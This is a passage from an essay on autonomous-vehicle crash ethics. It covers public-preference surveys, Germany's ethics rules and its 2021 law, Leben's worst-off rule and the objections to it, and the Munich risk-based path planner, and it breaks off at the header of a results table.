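The table shows the same calculation for the other personal features in Bigman and Gray's second study. It gives the largest effect that people who didn't choose equal treatment could have produced, assuming they all always favoured the same people as the Moral Machine's visitors did.

| Feature | Wanted cars to ignore it | Largest effect from everyone else | Moral Machine effect |
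|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 61.1% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Fitness | 88.8% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Gender | 92.6% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Social status | 84.7% | 0.15 | 0.35 |

For age, fitness and gender, much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing an average with a majority. The samples also differ, so the figures should not match exactly. The gap is largest for status, which is also the feature on which people's slider answers differed from their choices in the dilemmas. People seem to favour executives when they must choose one side, but reject the idea when they can ask for equal treatment.

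### What a car that treats people equally would do

A car that ignores age still needs a rule for choosing its course. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) therefore distinguishes impartiality, which only forbids the car to consider personal features, from the rule that determines what the car does. A car can be impartial by choosing at random, by alternating between the two kinds of victim or by always staying on course. Always staying on course is impartial because it ignores who is in the car's path, though it doesn't give people an equal chance, since the person in the path always dies.

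In a November 2023 survey, 102 people each answered nine questions about whom a car should protect. The questions set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person and a man against a woman. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial option: staying on course, choosing at random or alternating. On average, 76% of people chose the impartial option when it was staying on course, 67% when it was a random choice and 61% when it was alternating.

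Participants' answers depended more on whether the people differed in gender, status or age than on a general rule of impartiality. They chose impartiality in 90% of answers about gender and 74% about status, but only 41% about age, where most preferred to save the child. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 102 participants. Support for ignoring age has also ranged from 41% to 77% across three studies that described equal treatment differently, so it is hard to say that the public has a settled view on age.

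The choice among impartial rules can change the death toll. In the three-path example, a car that always brakes in its lane causes 40 deaths per 1,000 crashes, and one that picks a path at random causes 33. Both cars treat people equally in the sense that Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman mean.

### Certain deaths on a screen

The Moral Machine showed its visitors exactly who everyone was and who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. Participants also made their choices calmly and about somebody else's car, and they may act differently at the wheel.

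In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld and colleagues had participants wear headsets and control a virtual car that was heading for two obstacles. The participants had to choose which one to hit. The obstacles could be objects, animals or people. A simple model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted the participants' choices well. The choices became less consistent under severe time pressure, which the researchers saw as an argument for letting software decide.

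The experiment supports Goodall's point that programmers can do better than a panicking driver. It's less useful as a guide to what the software should value, because participants again had to sacrifice one side or the other, and forced choices tend to produce a ranking even if people would rather not have one.

Krügel's German survey suggests that uncertain outcomes may change people's answers more, because its participants accepted some risk themselves to benefit others. The Moral Machine's results cannot show how its visitors would have made such a trade. In the three-path example, the visitors' weak preference for sparing pedestrians favours steering into the wall, and their even weaker preference for staying on course favours braking. Neither preference shows how people would compare a 4% risk to the pedestrian with a 2.8% risk to the occupant.

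### From preferences to rules

Even a perfect survey would only establish what people prefer. Concluding from this alone that a car ought to follow those preferences is what philosophers call the is-ought fallacy. Hölzer objects that data on moral intuitions may show how people judge, but not whether their judgments are justified.

Bigman and Gray ask readers to suppose that the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would treat that as a reason to build racist cars. The experiment's actual finding on social status raises the same problem, since the preference was stronger in more unequal countries and visitors rejected it on the sliders. According to Hölzer, Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, has explained that the team included status to show the limits of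 using such experiments to guide policy.

Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers should know what the public thinks, partly because people's willingness to buy the cars depends on their views. They do not claim that governments should follow the survey results. But a government that refuses to give children priority would have to explain why, and they expect a strong backlash when an autonomous car sacrifices a child.

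That prediction may be wrong. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman describe experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara in which people were morally outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular group, even a group they did not favour. A random choice caused less outrage. A car that deliberately killed an old man to save a child might therefore also cause a backlash.

Paulo and Kirchmair accept in their book that a majority can be wrong, but they don't want to leave the decision to moral philosophers either. They start from collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method by the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane. The method first screens public preferences for bias and for survey flaws, such as a missing option for equal treatment, and then compares the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. The better a policy fits both, the more support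 it has.

When the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker, because these rights emerged from long international negotiation over fundamental values. Their main example is age. Moral Machine participants strongly preferred to save the young, while 61.1% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted equal treatment. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while utilitarianism would favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. Since public opinion and moral theory are both divided, Paulo and Kirchmair apply the right to equality, which includes a ban on age discrimination in most jurisdictions, and conclude that cars should ignore age.

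This is a reasonable answer to the is-ought objection, since no preference becomes policy just because it is popular. But it leaves open how much the public's views can change the rules. If human rights only break ties, a large enough majority with some moral theory behind it could justify ranking people by age or status. If human rights can also overrule a clear result, the public chooses only among rules that respect them, and the surveys on age make no difference. The second version seems safer, and Paulo and Kirchmair lean towards it when they write that preferences which violate human rights should concern us.

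Hölzer also doubts the method because it does not specify how to balance public opinion against moral theory. He suspects that the appeal to human rights mostly repeats a conclusion moral theory had already reached, since Kantian ethics also forbids discrimination. He adds that human rights can rule out some policies without showing which of the others to choose.

The three-path example shows this last difficulty. Neither braking in lane nor steering into the wall depends on anyone's personal features, so the right to equality permits either. Paulo and Kirchmair's rules also include reducing risk, which is a reason to steer into the wall, and limiting active interference, which is a reason to brake. They call risk reduction the overarching principle, so with these fixed figures the car should hit the wall. Hölzer starts from the same rules but concludes that a real car should brake, because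 it cannot predict the results of a swerve well enough to know that swerving would reduce the risk.

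## Forbidding any ranking of people: Germany's ethics rules and its 2021 law

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has forbidden the software in autonomous cars to weigh one life against another by personal features such as age or sex. Lawmakers took this ban from ethics rules that a government commission published in 2017. The commission also considered whether the number of victims should count and whether a car may steer at a bystander, but the provision does not mention either.

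Germany's federal transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met on 30 September 2016, a few days before von Hugo said that a car should save the person inside it. Udo di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, the president of the German automobile club and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 2017 report contains 20 rules, several of them about unavoidable crashes.

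Above all, the commission wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas from arising. Rule 5 calls for defensive driving, good sensors and brakes, and if necessary keeping the cars to streets they can handle. Under Rule 7, cars must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. The commission had some doubts even about this rule, because a damaged road tanker could spill its oil and a crash could cut off a region's electricity. It kept the rule because simply putting people first works in most cases and cars cannot yet predict such consequences.

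### Rule 9

Rule 9 deals with crashes in which every path endangers somebody. It has four parts:

- The software must not distinguish between people by personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution).
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

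The ban on using personal features would stop a car from acting on many of the preferences in the Moral Machine results, such as sparing young people, women and athletes. The ban applies only to unavoidable crashes, so a car may still slow down because the people beside the road are children.

The ban on offsetting is harder to combine with the permission to reduce injuries. Offsetting victims means treating one person's death as justified because it saves others. But in a dilemma, software can hardly reduce the number of injuries without sometimes choosing the path that injures one person instead of three. The commission based the ban on a court ruling and the permission on an argument about risk, and it never fully reconciled them.

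### The hijacked aircraft

The court ruling concerned a counter-terrorism power in Germany's Aviation Security Act, which had authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if somebody intended to use it to kill people. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void.

One reason was that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for this kind of disaster relief. The other was that the law violated the right to life combined with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the constitution. A state that kills passengers to save people on the ground treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation, according to the court's summary, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

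In the court's view, a life has the same protection however little of it remains, so it did not matter that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. This is a problem for any crash-choice rule that counts the years a victim has left, such as the one that turned Goodall's car towards the 70-year-old. The judges also called it an "unrealistic fiction" that people who board an aircraft consent to being shot down in an emergency. They doubted that officials would always have complete information about what was happening on board, and a car's software can also lack complete information about a crash.

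The judges treated the hijackers differently. The constitutional right to life would not prevent the state from shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board, because they created the danger and could end it at any time by giving up their plan. Nor would it prevent the state from shooting down an aircraft with no pilot or passengers. Similarly, an empty robotaxi can hit a wall to spare a pedestrian without raising any question of human dignity.

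A pedestrian who steps into the road may have been careless but, unlike the attackers, did not set out to hurt anyone and cannot prevent the crash half a second before impact. The ruling therefore gives no reason to treat the pedestrian's life as less worthy of protection.

The ruling does not apply directly to cars, because it concerned officials who would deliberately kill particular people. A programmer works years before the crash, does not know who will be in it, and usually deals with risks of a few per cent. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered this difference important.

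### The commission's disagreement about numbers

The commission reasoned that software designed to minimise the number of victims need not violate human dignity, provided it lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Since nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, the commission held that the rule was in the eventual victims' interest too. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers everyone's risk of infection. Gogoll and Müller argue for a single mandatory ethics setting on much the same grounds.

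This condition is very hard to meet. If every car in the three-path example steered into the wall instead of braking in its lane, the effect on a person would depend on how often they were the pedestrian in such crashes and how often they were the occupant.

| How the person is involved | Risk if cars brake in lane | Risk if cars hit the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in three crashes out of four | 30 | 7 |
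| Equally often pedestrian and occupant | 20 | 14 |
| Occupant in three crashes out of four | 10 | 21 |

The figures are deaths per 1,000 crashes. Choosing the wall cuts the total risk to these three people by 30%, from 60 to 42, but more than doubles the risk to the person who is usually the occupant. A rule that must benefit everyone equally would therefore exclude almost any choice between pedestrians and occupants.

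The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, although its own argument suggested this. It classed any killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as wrong, without exception. But it added that the answer might be different if several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many of them as possible. It had not brought its discussions of this point "to a satisfactory end" or reached full consensus, and it recommended further study.

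Suppose a skidding car is heading for four people in its lane and can steer just enough to hit either three of them or one. All four are already in danger, and the commission thought it reasonable in such cases to demand the path that kills the fewest people. If the fourth person is on the pavement instead, steering away from the three kills somebody who was safe, and the ban on offsetting applies.

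This distinction suggests a sensible reading of Rule 9 as a whole. Software may reduce the number of victims among people already in danger, but it may not endanger anyone else. Hübner and White reached a similar position. The commission did not settle on this reading, however, and developers would still have to decide who counts as already in danger.

The commission compared the software to an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable for it if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk.

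### Necessity and the driver on the cliff road

In Rule 8, the commission explains why it did not want programmers to settle these cases in advance. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court can hold that the killing was unlawful and still excuse a driver who acted under extreme pressure.

A court makes that judgment afterwards, based on one driver's circumstances. A programmer is not under the same pressure as the driver, and a rule in the software would instruct every car to do what a court might excuse in one frightened person. The commission concluded that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, about the commission member Christoph Lütge, has the heading "Programmers should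 not decide who lives and who dies".

The commission gave the example of a driver on a hillside road where children are playing, who must either go over the cliff or risk killing the children. A human driver decides whether to accept their own death, but in an automated car a programmer has already made that decision for them. The commission thought that, even if the programmer's decision was right, it threatened self-determination and created a danger that the state would prescribe the "correct" choice. It held that nobody, including a car's user, has a duty to sacrifice their life for others.

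This argument is weaker than it looks, because programming the car to always stay on the road, rather than sacrifice its occupant, also takes the decision away from the occupant. The children have no say in either case.

### The three clauses of the 2021 law

In March 2021 the federal government sent parliament the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), a bill to admit autonomous cars to regular traffic. The Bundestag (2021) passed it with amendments on 20 May. Section 1e(2) no. 2 requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system, and three clauses set out what the system must do.

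Clause (a) requires a design that avoids and reduces harm. Clause (b) applies when the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as a person's health or somebody's property. The system must then consider how important each interest is, with human life as the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, clause (c) forbids any further weighting by personal features.

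| Issue | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Section 1e(2) no. 2, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People against property | People first | Human life first |
| Personal features | No distinction | No weighting |
| Offsetting victims | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Number of injuries | Reducing it may be justifiable | Duty to reduce harm, numbers not mentioned |
| Uninvolved people | Others must not sacrifice them | Not mentioned |

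The German government said it could not regulate individual dilemmas because any list of them would have gaps. It preferred a general rule that gives programmers a framework, and accepted that any such rule must respect human dignity and the right to life.

### What the law leaves open

The number of people in a group is not a personal feature of anyone in it, so clause (c) does not forbid the software from counting people. A duty to reduce harm seems to require counting. TU Braunschweig (2023) takes the stricter view that an algorithm must not base its choice on the number of people who would be injured. This goes further than the wording of the Act or Rule 9, which leaves some room for reducing injuries. The aircraft ruling could still support the strict view, because it does not let the state kill a few innocent people to save many. Only a court could settle the matter. Boening and Canny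 (2021) also look to constitutional and human rights law for guidance on balancing the competing values.

The Act does not specify how its priority for human life applies when the alternative is serious injury. Suppose one path carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing someone, and the other is certain to break the legs of five people but will kill nobody. The car must injure the five if "highest priority" means that life always comes first, but it may accept the small risk of a death if the phrase means only that death has the greatest weight. Which meaning applies would affect far more crashes than the ban on ranking people by age.

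Software can also use a personal feature without giving anyone's life more weight. As Goodall's figures on age showed, a car that counts each life equally and minimises expected deaths tends to hit a younger person rather than a frailer, older one. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, so it seems to rule this out. The Act forbids weighting, so a manufacturer might argue that its software had only estimated the probability of death. Accepting that argument would defeat much of the purpose of the ban. Helmets probably fall outside both texts, because they are something a person wears.

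Sitting inside the car is also not a personal feature, so clause (c) does not clearly forbid software that favours occupants. Daimler, however, said in 2016 that German law did not allow a decision for one person and against another. The clause also does not deal with detectors that recognise some groups of people later than others, because no one has weighed people against each other in that case.

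### The German rules and the three-path example

In the three-path example, steering left is hard to defend. It endangers a cyclist who had nothing to do with the emergency, which is close to what Rule 9 means by sacrificing an uninvolved person. It also causes more deaths in total than hitting the wall, 31 compared with 28. But if the cyclist wears a helmet, the total for steering left falls to 26, and clause (a) would favour that path if it refers to total harm. None of the three clauses clearly prevents this. An argument for sparing the cyclist would have to rely on the constitution or on Rule 9, which is not law.

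As with Hübner and White's proposal, some lawyers might deny that the cyclist is uninvolved. Rule 9 protects people who take no part in creating the risks of mobility, and a cyclist in traffic creates some risk, though much less than a car does. A wider reading of "uninvolved" seems fairer, because the cyclist did nothing to cause this crash.

The German rules do not settle whether the car should brake or steer into the wall. The duty to reduce harm supports steering into the wall, which would cause 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 crashes. The commission's view that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their life supports braking, although a 2.8% risk of death is much less than a sacrifice. Neither choice depends on anyone's personal features, and a manufacturer could defend either if someone is in the car. If the car is empty, it must steer into the wall, because the rules give priority to human life.

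### From the statute to the software

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), describes how the car should apply the Act. The car must detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects. It must then weigh the risks to all the interests affected, following the three clauses, and predict how everyone will move. Finally, it must carry out a suitable manoeuvre, in particular braking or swerving.

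The only physical quantity in the passage is a limit on braking. The software must assume that moving vehicles can slow by at most 10 metres per second every second, so an engineer can calculate that a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs at least 9.6 m to stop. There is no comparable figure for how many injuries are as bad as a death, or for how much risk the car may impose on a bystander.

Developers can easily code the ban on personal features by giving every life the same weight and keeping age and sex out of the planner's inputs. The ban on offsetting is much harder to code, because a planner that adds up the harm to different people, as Goodall's formula does, accepts more harm to one person in return for less harm to others whenever it picks the lowest total.

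One solution would be to discard every path that endangers an uninvolved person and then choose the lowest total among the rest. In the three-path example, the car would hit the wall whether or not the cyclist wore a helmet. But a fourth path might be a slight swerve with a risk of 5 to the pedestrian, 1 to the cyclist and 1 to the occupant. The car would have to reject it because of the risk to the cyclist, although it would lead to 7 deaths per 1,000 crashes instead of 28. Cars also impose small risks on cyclists whenever they overtake them. A workable rule therefore needs a risk threshold, and neither the commission nor the Act provides one, so the developers have to choose it.

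The ordinance lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves the cars, demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, so officials can at least find out what the manufacturer chose. The commission had wanted to go further, with public guidance on programming and review by an independent body.

The German government's bill also required a car's keeper to store data on crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves, including the car's position, speed and software version. These records could reveal some of the near-crashes that are missing from American crash reports. But the required data did not include the paths that the planner considered and rejected, so investigators might still not learn whether the car had chosen between people.

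Under the bill, a remote supervisor can approve manoeuvres or switch off the driving function, but the car must reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger other people.

### The European Union and China

Few cars have had to follow the German rules so far. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reported in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that autonomous cars had not yet reached German roads in significant numbers. They may operate only in areas that the authorities have individually approved. Some German manufacturers plan to launch robotaxis in 2026. According to studies and companies, the biggest obstacle is the lack of internationally harmonised rules, because a manufacturer cannot recover its costs in Germany alone.

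The European Union adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, in August 2022. An approval is valid in every member state, but as of May 2026 it was available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles. Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* examines what its abstract calls the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in the German Act and the EU regulation. The term fits the German Act, which forbids one basis for choosing between people but does not specify how the car should choose.

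In China, manufacturers need approval from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before mass-produced autonomous cars may use public roads. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving*, find no consensus on whether the software should favour passengers, favour pedestrians or choose at random. They note that an operator owes its passengers a duty of care that it does not owe to pedestrians, but they do not think the operator is guilty of negligence or homicide if a passenger dies because the car could not save both the passenger and a pedestrian. They consider it highly contentious for a car to hit someone outside to protect its occupants, since this could amount to actively harming that person.

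Chen and Liu want humans to remain the ultimate decision-makers in these dilemmas, but they also accept that developers must program the response in advance and tell regulators and users about it. Nobody has time to step in during the last second before a crash, so developers and regulators would have to make the human decision earlier, when they approve the software.

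## Sharing the risk: the worst-off rule and the Munich path planner

German law forbids the software to rank people, but leaves developers to decide how to divide the danger among them. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed the worst-off rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car finds the greatest danger that any one person would face on each path, then takes the path where that danger is lowest. A research group in Munich later built a path planner that combines concern for the worst-off person with several other principles, and tested it in simulated traffic.

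### Leben's rule

The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked in 1971 what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. He answered that they would choose the rules that were best for those who ended up worst off. This is called the maximin principle because it maximises the minimum. Leben applies the same reasoning to a crash, asking what the people involved would choose if they didn't know which of them they would be.

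Harsanyi, whose argument supports minimising total harm, expects people in this position to choose based on their average risk, while Leben expects them to choose based on the worst place they could get.

A philosophy blog, Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), sets out the procedure:

1. For each path, estimate every person's chance of survival and note the lowest.
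2. Take the path whose lowest chance is highest.
3. If paths tie, remove the tied values and compare the next lowest. If nothing separates the paths in the end, choose at random.

In the three-path example, the chances of survival are as follows.

| Path | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| B: steer left | 99.5% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
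| C: into the wall | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

The car steers left because the highest risk to any one person on that path is 25 in 1,000, compared with 28 for hitting the wall and 40 for braking. More people die this way than if the car hits the wall. The rule also doesn't account for how each person came to be in danger, so it doesn't matter that the cyclist was safe until the car turned.

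The blog's example has one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, each pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. Everyone else has a 99% chance in either case. The worst-off rule makes the car brake because 5% is better than 1%, even though an average of 3.8 people would die, compared with 1.0 if it swerved. If the two percentages were swapped, the car would swerve. A car could hardly estimate survival chances precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, yet whether it puts one person or four in grave danger depends on that difference.

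As with Goodall's formula, the rule can favour people who are more easily hurt. If the cyclist's risk on path B were 30 instead of 25, the car would hit the wall, and a helmet that lowered the risk to 25 would turn the car back towards the cyclist. Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare, so precautions still benefit people overall. He also allows that the software could count the years of life at stake, using health services' measure of quality-adjusted life years. This would conflict with the German ban on weighing people by age, and Philosophical Disquisitions points out that people would have to carry devices that broadcast their scores to passing cars.

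The third step of the procedure can be read in two ways, so two programmers could both believe that they had implemented Leben's rule and produce cars that behave differently. Suppose a car must hit either one person or five, and anyone it hits has a 5% chance of survival. If the software removes every 5% from the comparison, only people who are safe remain on both paths, so it chooses at random. If it removes one 5% from each path, four remain on the path that hits five people, so it spares the five.

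### Keeling's objections

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject the rule. One objection is that it gives the worst-off person too much weight, so a tiny gain for that person can outweigh large losses for many others.

Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian, who would then have a 41% risk of death, or a minibus, whose ten passengers would each have a 40% risk. The worst-off rule sends the car into the minibus because this lowers the largest risk that anyone faces from 41% to 40%. On average, four people would die instead of 0.41. The rule would make the same choice if the minibus had 50 passengers, of whom 20 would die on average.

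Self-interested people seem unlikely to agree to this. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people has an average risk of 3.7% if the car hits the pedestrian and 36% if it hits the minibus. They would prefer that the car hit the minibus only if they treated a one-in-eleven chance of being the pedestrian as a certainty.

Keeling makes a related point using continuity, an assumption from standard decision theory. Suppose you prefer having a coffee to going without, and going without to dying. Under continuity, there should be some chance of death small enough for you to accept it to get the coffee. People accept such a chance when they cross a busy road to a café, but someone who looked only at the worst possible outcome never would. Daskal (2015) argues in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that the real disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls is over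 continuity. A defender of Leben could therefore reject continuity, but would then have to explain why people are right to cross the road.

Rawls was also concerned with how primary goods, such as rights and income, are distributed. Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is a good of this kind, even if survival is. After the crash, each person is either alive or dead. If the software could predict with certainty who would die, the version of the rule that removes tied values one at a time would save the greater number. So the car hits the minibus only because the software can't predict which passengers will die, which seems a poor reason to let more people die.

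Leben replies that results like these look less strange to someone who really imagines not knowing which person in the crash they would be, and that every moral rule produces some strange results if a machine follows it consistently. The second point is true, but it does not show that all rules produce equally strange results.

It would help more to change the rule slightly, so that the software treats nearly equal risks as tied and compares the next-highest risks. With a margin of two percentage points, the pedestrian's 41% and a passenger's 40% would tie, and the car would spare the minibus because nine other passengers are also at 40%. In the three-path example, a margin of 5 in 1,000 would make paths B and C tie at 25 and 28. The next-highest risk is 5 on path B and 0 on path C, so the car would take path C and hit the wall. The problem would remain for differences larger than the margin,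 so the car would still protect a pedestrian at 43% over the whole minibus.

Another reply applies the veil of ignorance to people's lifetimes of road use instead of to single crashes. Among people who use the roads in much the same way, the worst-off rule would then select the wall, as the total-harm rule does.

### How the Munich planner estimates risk

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) defends maximin by arguing that morality developed to make self-interested creatures cooperate. On this view, designing a moral rule is an engineering problem like building a bridge, where some solutions are objectively better than others, and maximin is the best one known. He warns programmers against making a robot's ethics a "sampler platter" of intuitions and principles.

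The Munich planner combines several principles by design. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 as *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. An earlier paper, Geisslinger (2021), had introduced a cost function that accounted for total risk, equality and the worst-off. Geisslinger developed the planner further in a doctoral thesis, with Leben as one of the examiners.

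For each candidate path, the planner calculates a separate risk for every road user:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability that the car collides with that person or vehicle, and H is the harm they would suffer, from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible).

To find p, the planner uses a neural network that predicts each road user's movement from a map and up to two seconds of their past movement. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network predicts the most likely position and the uncertainty around it. The planner then calculates the probability that the road user will be in the space the car will occupy. This calculation leaves out other sources of error, such as a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

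Harm depends mainly on how suddenly the collision changes a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B:

Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The m's are masses, the v's are speeds and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kg at 32 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by 1.5 km/h. A second formula converts this change into harm:

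H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people enclosed by a vehicle and people who are not. The term c_area accounts for which part of a vehicle is hit. At first the data made a crash on the driver's side look worse than one on the passenger's side, only because the driver's seat is always occupied, so the researchers made the model symmetrical.

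H is the probability of an injury that doctors class as serious or worse. The calculation leaves out age and sex, as German law requires. It also treats death like any other serious injury, because the researchers did not want to decide whether dying is worse than a lifelong disability. But the German Act gives human life the highest priority, so a planner that scores fatal and disabling crashes alike may not satisfy it.

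The risk of collision changes as the car moves along a path, so the planner records each road user's highest value of p × H.

### A limit on risk and four principles

Before comparing costs, the planner discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as at least one path stays within the limit. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), tested this on a simulated country road, with the car behind a slow scooter and trucks coming the other way. The car overtook when there was no limit but stayed behind the scooter when the limit was one in ten million, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking. For this to work, the car had to plan two seconds ahead, because one second was too short to show the danger.

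The limit matters much less in an unavoidable crash, when every path may exceed it. The planner then considers all the paths again, ignores comfort and progress, and goes by risk alone. Four terms make up the cost of risk:

- Total risk: J_B = Σ R_i / n, the average risk of the n road users.
- Equality: J_E = Σ |R_i − R_j| / (number of pairs), the average difference between two road users' risks.
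- Worst-off: J_M = (largest H_i)^γ, the most severe harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent γ is at least 1 and keeps this term from swamping the others.
- Responsibility: J_R = Σ r_i R_i, where r_i runs from 0 to just under 1 and is higher for people who caused the danger.

The planner multiplies each term by a weight and adds them up, with responsibility as a deduction:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

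The Munich planner's worst-off term measures only how badly the car would hurt each person if it hit them, whereas Leben's rule compares people's chances of survival, which also depend on how likely the car is to hit them.

Geisslinger justifies the mixture with three invented choices between two options, in which each principle goes astray on its own.

| Principle | Option it chooses | Option it rejects |
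|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Worst-off | Both are certain to suffer harm, 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

These failures are not equally bad. Many people would defend the total-risk choice, whereas the equality choice is far worse for both people.

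Responsibility depends partly on traffic law. The planner works out the area that each road user could reach both physically and legally. If a collision would happen outside a road user's area, for example because a cyclist has ignored a red light, that person is responsible and their risk counts for less. The planner also always slightly discounts the risk to people in motor vehicles, because heavy, fast vehicles bring most of the danger into traffic. The discount never reaches 100%, so the risk to the person at fault always carries some weight. The researchers left the exact values open and admit that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

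### The terms applied to the three-path example

The equality term compares the risks for each pair of people. On path B, the pedestrian's and cyclist's risks differ by 20, the pedestrian's and occupant's by 4, and the cyclist's and occupant's by 24, for a total of 48. The totals for paths A and C are 80 and 56. Dividing each total by three gives the average difference.

| Term | A: brake in lane | B: steer left | C: into the wall |
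|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk (average) | 13.3 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Equality (average difference) | 26.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 |

Hitting the wall gives the lower total risk and steering left at the cyclist spreads the risk more equally, so the car's choice depends on how the two terms are weighted. If they count equally, the car steers at the cyclist. Geisslinger later took weights from a survey, 0.53 for total risk and 0.12 for equality, and with these the car hits the wall. It steers at the cyclist only when equality has more than three-eighths of the weight of total risk.

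The worst-off term, which has a weight of 0.35 in the survey, requires information that the example does not include. If harm means the chance of dying if hit, γ is 1, and every collision is certain, the largest harms on the three paths are 40, 25 and 28, and the car steers left with either set of weights. If the car instead has an even chance of missing the cyclist, but the cyclist's overall risk of death is still 25, a collision must be twice as dangerous. The largest harm on path B is then 50, and the car hits the wall with either set of weights.

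If the pedestrian was half responsible for the danger, their risk of 40 counts as 20 in the total-risk term, and braking becomes the best path on that term. With the survey's weights, the car would then brake into the pedestrian if the worst-off term did not prevent it.

Equal weights can also make the planner favor a path that is worse for one person and better for no one. If the occupant's risk on path B rises from 1 to 5 and the other risks stay the same, the total-risk term rises by 1.3, but the equality term falls by 2.7 because the three risks are closer together. A planner with equal weights therefore scores the more dangerous version as better. With any number of people, this can happen to the person at lowest risk whenever equality has more than half the weight of total risk. The survey's weights avoid this problem, but the 2023 paper tested the planner with equal weights.

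### 2,000 simulated scenarios

The researchers ran the planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems set in cities, on country roads and on highways in countries including Germany, the United States and China. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. The researchers compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, whose cost function ignored risk.

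In the 2023 paper's test, the mixed planner left its own car with risks similar to the selfish planner's, while the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower. Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey's weights and also with each principle alone. The table adds up the harm values, each on the scale from 0 to 1, from all the simulated collisions.

| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Pedestrians and other unprotected road users (included in everyone else) | Total |
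|---|---|---|---|---|
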